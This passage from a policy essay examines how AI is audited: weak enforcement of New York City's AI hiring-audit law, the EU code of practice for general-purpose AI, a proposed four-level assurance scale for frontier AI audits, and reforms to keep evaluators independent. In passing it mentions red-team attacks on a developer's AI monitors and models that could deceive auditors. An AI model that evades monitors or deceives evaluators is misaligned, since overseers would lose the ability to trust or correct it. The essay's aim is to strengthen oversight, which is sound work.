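The researchers could not determine whether the other 373 employers in the first study were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. The researchers call the result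 "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit doesn't show whether the employer needed one.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more, so an employer with bad results may prefer to risk the fine.

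In 2020, vendors who doubted their software could choose not to invite an auditor. A legal duty should have ended this kind of selection, but much of it returned because employers can decide whether the law applies.

### What happened when someone checked the checker?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged this enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

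After the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Some of these concerned the auditor's independence.

This second review is the closest thing in hiring to Gujarat's back-checks, in which a second team repeated the first one's measurements. The first reviewer missed so much that it probably missed problems elsewhere too. But both reviews covered only published documents, so they couldn't show whether the ratios were right. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the reviews left out employers that had published nothing, which are the harder problem.

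The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. Among other things, it promised to consult the city's technology office, track the yearly deadlines and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

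Limited resources are a fair excuse for doing less, but the department's confidence that few employers are breaking the law is harder to defend. Applicants can't complain about a missing audit if they don't know the employer's software needed one. *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

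Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

### The European code and the supply of evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI as a growing source of pressure for outside testing. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign and comply with the code are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. In return, they must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. By January 2026 many developers had signed, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

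The duty applies only as far as a developer can find qualified evaluators. The exception is reasonable, since the paper estimates that only a few hundred people evaluate frontier AI full-time at the specialized nonprofits and government institutes. But it could create a European version of null compliance. If a developer reports that it found nobody suitable, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it looked hard, or whether it turned someone down for being too critical.

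New York had an easier task in this respect, because an impact ratio takes only simple division to calculate, and 11 auditing firms were soon producing them. Testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon requires rare expertise and a version of the model without safeguards. If a law required such tests now, the result could mostly be long waits for qualified evaluators or, worse, new firms willing to sign whatever the law required.

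### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want an audit's readers to know how much it could have missed. They propose four levels of assurance, and the higher levels rely less on the company's honesty.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What could still escape them | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests of particular systems, and largely the company's word | Undisclosed systems, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 for a few weeks to a few months |
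| 2 | Mostly direct evidence, gathered over months | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment | Accredited organisations, with specialists where needed | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Full access to the company's activities, and monitoring over several years | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several accredited auditors whom the company doesn't pay, and an oversight body | Several million dollars a year |
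| 4 | Monitoring designed to catch even a determined and well-funded cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Accredited auditors, probably with governments | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends it for all frontier developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes level 3 as very difficult at present and level 4 as infeasible. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are loose.

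METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which relied partly on OpenAI's unverified assurances, illustrates why such labels would help. METR explained that reliance at length, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would have missed it. A "level 1" label next to the conclusion would keep the warning with it when others repeated it, whereas ORCAA's carefully worded limits were not repeated with its praise for HireVue.

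The labels could also mislead, because a company could advertise a "level 2 audit" as though the number described how safe its model is. The number describes how thorough the audit was, and a thorough audit can establish with great confidence that a system is dangerous.

The paper is weakest on auditors' financial independence. Auditors at level 2 must disclose their terms, have other sources of income and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from a developer. But the developer can keep paying them until level 3, which nobody can reach yet. Full access and continuous monitoring may need new technology, but paying auditors from a common fund, as Gujarat did in 2009, does not.

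The researchers recommend more research instead of choosing a way to pay evaluators, because there is little evidence about which would suit frontier AI. That is fair, but the evidence against having the audited company pay is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative, and a pilot would produce more evidence. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they would gain from a larger market for audits, but they also know best what companies withhold.

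### Which reform closes which route?

A company can influence its evaluator through choice, payment, repeat work, scope and access. Few reforms touch more than two of these.

| Reform | What it addresses | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the evaluator | Choice, repeat work | There are few evaluators, and most specialize |
| A levy, a regulator's fund or an insurer pays | Payment | Whoever controls the money gains influence |
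| Accreditation, with a body that oversees auditors | Choice of an unfit or lenient auditor | It takes time to build and could shut out newcomers |
| A second evaluator repeats some of the tests | Leniency, whatever its cause | More people need sensitive access |
| The evaluator can publish without approval | Pressure to soften or bury findings | Some findings could help attackers or competitors |
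| The law protects good-faith uninvited testing | Choice and, for released models, access | Careless tests can harm outsiders |
| The company must give access or explain its refusal | Access, scope | Secrets may leak |

Gujarat could assign pollution auditors at random because any accredited firm could measure smoke. Frontier AI evaluators specialize, with Apollo concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could pick one with the wrong expertise. A third party could instead draw from the evaluators qualified for each type of risk, even if there were only two. The draw would hardly be random, but it would still serve the main purpose of assignment, which is to prevent developers from dropping an evaluator for writing a critical report.

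A fund would need about $10 million a year to pay for annual level 2 audits of ten developers at $1 million each. METR alone announced $71 million in commitments from six months of fundraising, so money is not the main obstacle, at least at that level. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers as possible payers, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This should work best for ordinary losses. An insurer's loss ends at the limit of its policy, so it has less reason to pay for investigating the risk of a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed that limit.

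Changing who pays would also do little for METR, which already takes no fees from developers. It would help evaluators such as Apollo and Irregular, and newcomers without rich donors.

**Accreditation.** The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. A nonprofit would write the standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke the accreditation of auditors who fell short. New York had no such body, and Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who disagreed even about which group to use as the comparison in an impact ratio, which a standard-setter could easily have settled. But many of Gujarat's auditors misreported even though they were accredited, so someone also needs to check accredited auditors' work.

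In a **back-check**, a second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. This is the most convincing of the reforms because it would reveal a lenient result without anyone having to prove what caused it. It is also harder than repeating a pollution reading. Frontier models don't give the same answer every time, so the two teams would need enough runs to distinguish a real disagreement from chance. Both would also need access to the developer's unreleased model. The second team could instead re-mark a sample of the first team's transcripts, which would need no new runs but would miss problems with the choice of tests.

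**Publication.** pymetrics' contract let the company remove proprietary information but not block the findings. AI developers could sign similar terms now, without new legislation. Publication is harder when the evidence itself is dangerous or valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted one to the public. This only works if someone other than the developer can object to a redaction. Otherwise the developer can label an embarrassing passage as sensitive, and the public can't tell the difference.

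**Uninvited testing.** People who probe a company's defences may have to break its terms of use, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. The paper recommends legal protection for good-faith testers who follow established practice. This would help most in testing a developer's system for detecting misuse, because an invited evaluator with special treatment can't properly test whether the system notices misuse by an ordinary customer. Legal protection wouldn't give testers access to unreleased models, and after the break-ins of 2026 it would need strict conditions about which systems they may touch.

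**Access.** When a client withholds records, financial auditors can qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, so that withholding information would hurt the company. They also suggest ways to find what a company has not disclosed, such as sampling its logs at random, rewarding whistleblowers, and accounting for its computing power to detect unreported large training runs.

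Evaluators could make themselves somewhat less dependent on developers by acting together. Each one now negotiates separately with a developer that can go elsewhere, and each may worry about losing future access. In December 2025 METR, SecureBio, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to coordinate on shared standards. If all its members insisted on the same right to publish, a developer would find it harder to get weaker terms by switching evaluators. But Apollo and Irregular were not founding members, so a developer could still seek weaker terms from them.

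### Does moving in cost an evaluator its distance?

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with continuing access to its models and staff. This addresses a problem that the other reforms do the least to solve, which is deciding what to examine. A fund or accreditation body cannot tell an evaluator which questions to ask about a system it has never seen, but someone who reads internal discussions may find a problem that nobody had thought to put in the contract. METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitors have already shown this advantage, since no test of a finished model could have replaced them.

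Evaluators can become biased toward a developer, and so more lenient, without being bribed. If they spend months with its staff, they will probably come to like some of them, learn their vocabulary and understand their difficulties. Researchers have found signs of such leniency among accountants and supplier inspectors, and AI evaluators are unlikely to be immune. Some evaluators may also hope for a job at the developer, which could pay far more than a nonprofit.

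Embedding also makes an evaluator easier to punish. A team that has spent a year learning one company's systems loses most of the benefit of that work if the company asks it to leave, while an outside tester that loses access to the next model still has its other projects. A developer that dislikes the early findings can also let a short agreement, such as Anthropic's eight-week one with METR, expire.

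METR disagreed with Anthropic in 2026 about an early warning threshold, despite their close relationship. But Anthropic's redactions to a later METR report show that a developer can let an evaluator see a great deal while letting the public see very little more than before. The public then depends more on the evaluator's judgement.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors work closely with the company, but with safeguards for their independence. Their level 3 calls for engagements of several years, several auditors, funding from outside the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. Some auditors would work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, in test environments that prevent the company from watching the tests, so that the staff who build a model don't learn which tests it will face.

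Until such an oversight body exists, a contract could provide some of the same protection:

- a fixed term that the developer can't cut short because of a finding
- a right to publish conclusions, with redactions that an outsider can review
- a ban on taking a job with the developer for a year or two after leaving
- regular replacement of the people, while the organisation stays and keeps its knowledge
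- a second evaluator, based elsewhere, with access to the first one's evidence

The last of these would probably be the hardest for a developer to accept, since it means sharing its most sensitive material with more outsiders. It would also do the most good, because an evaluator who has grown too comfortable with the developer is unlikely to notice it, but a colleague who reads the same transcripts and hasn't socialized with the developer's staff might.
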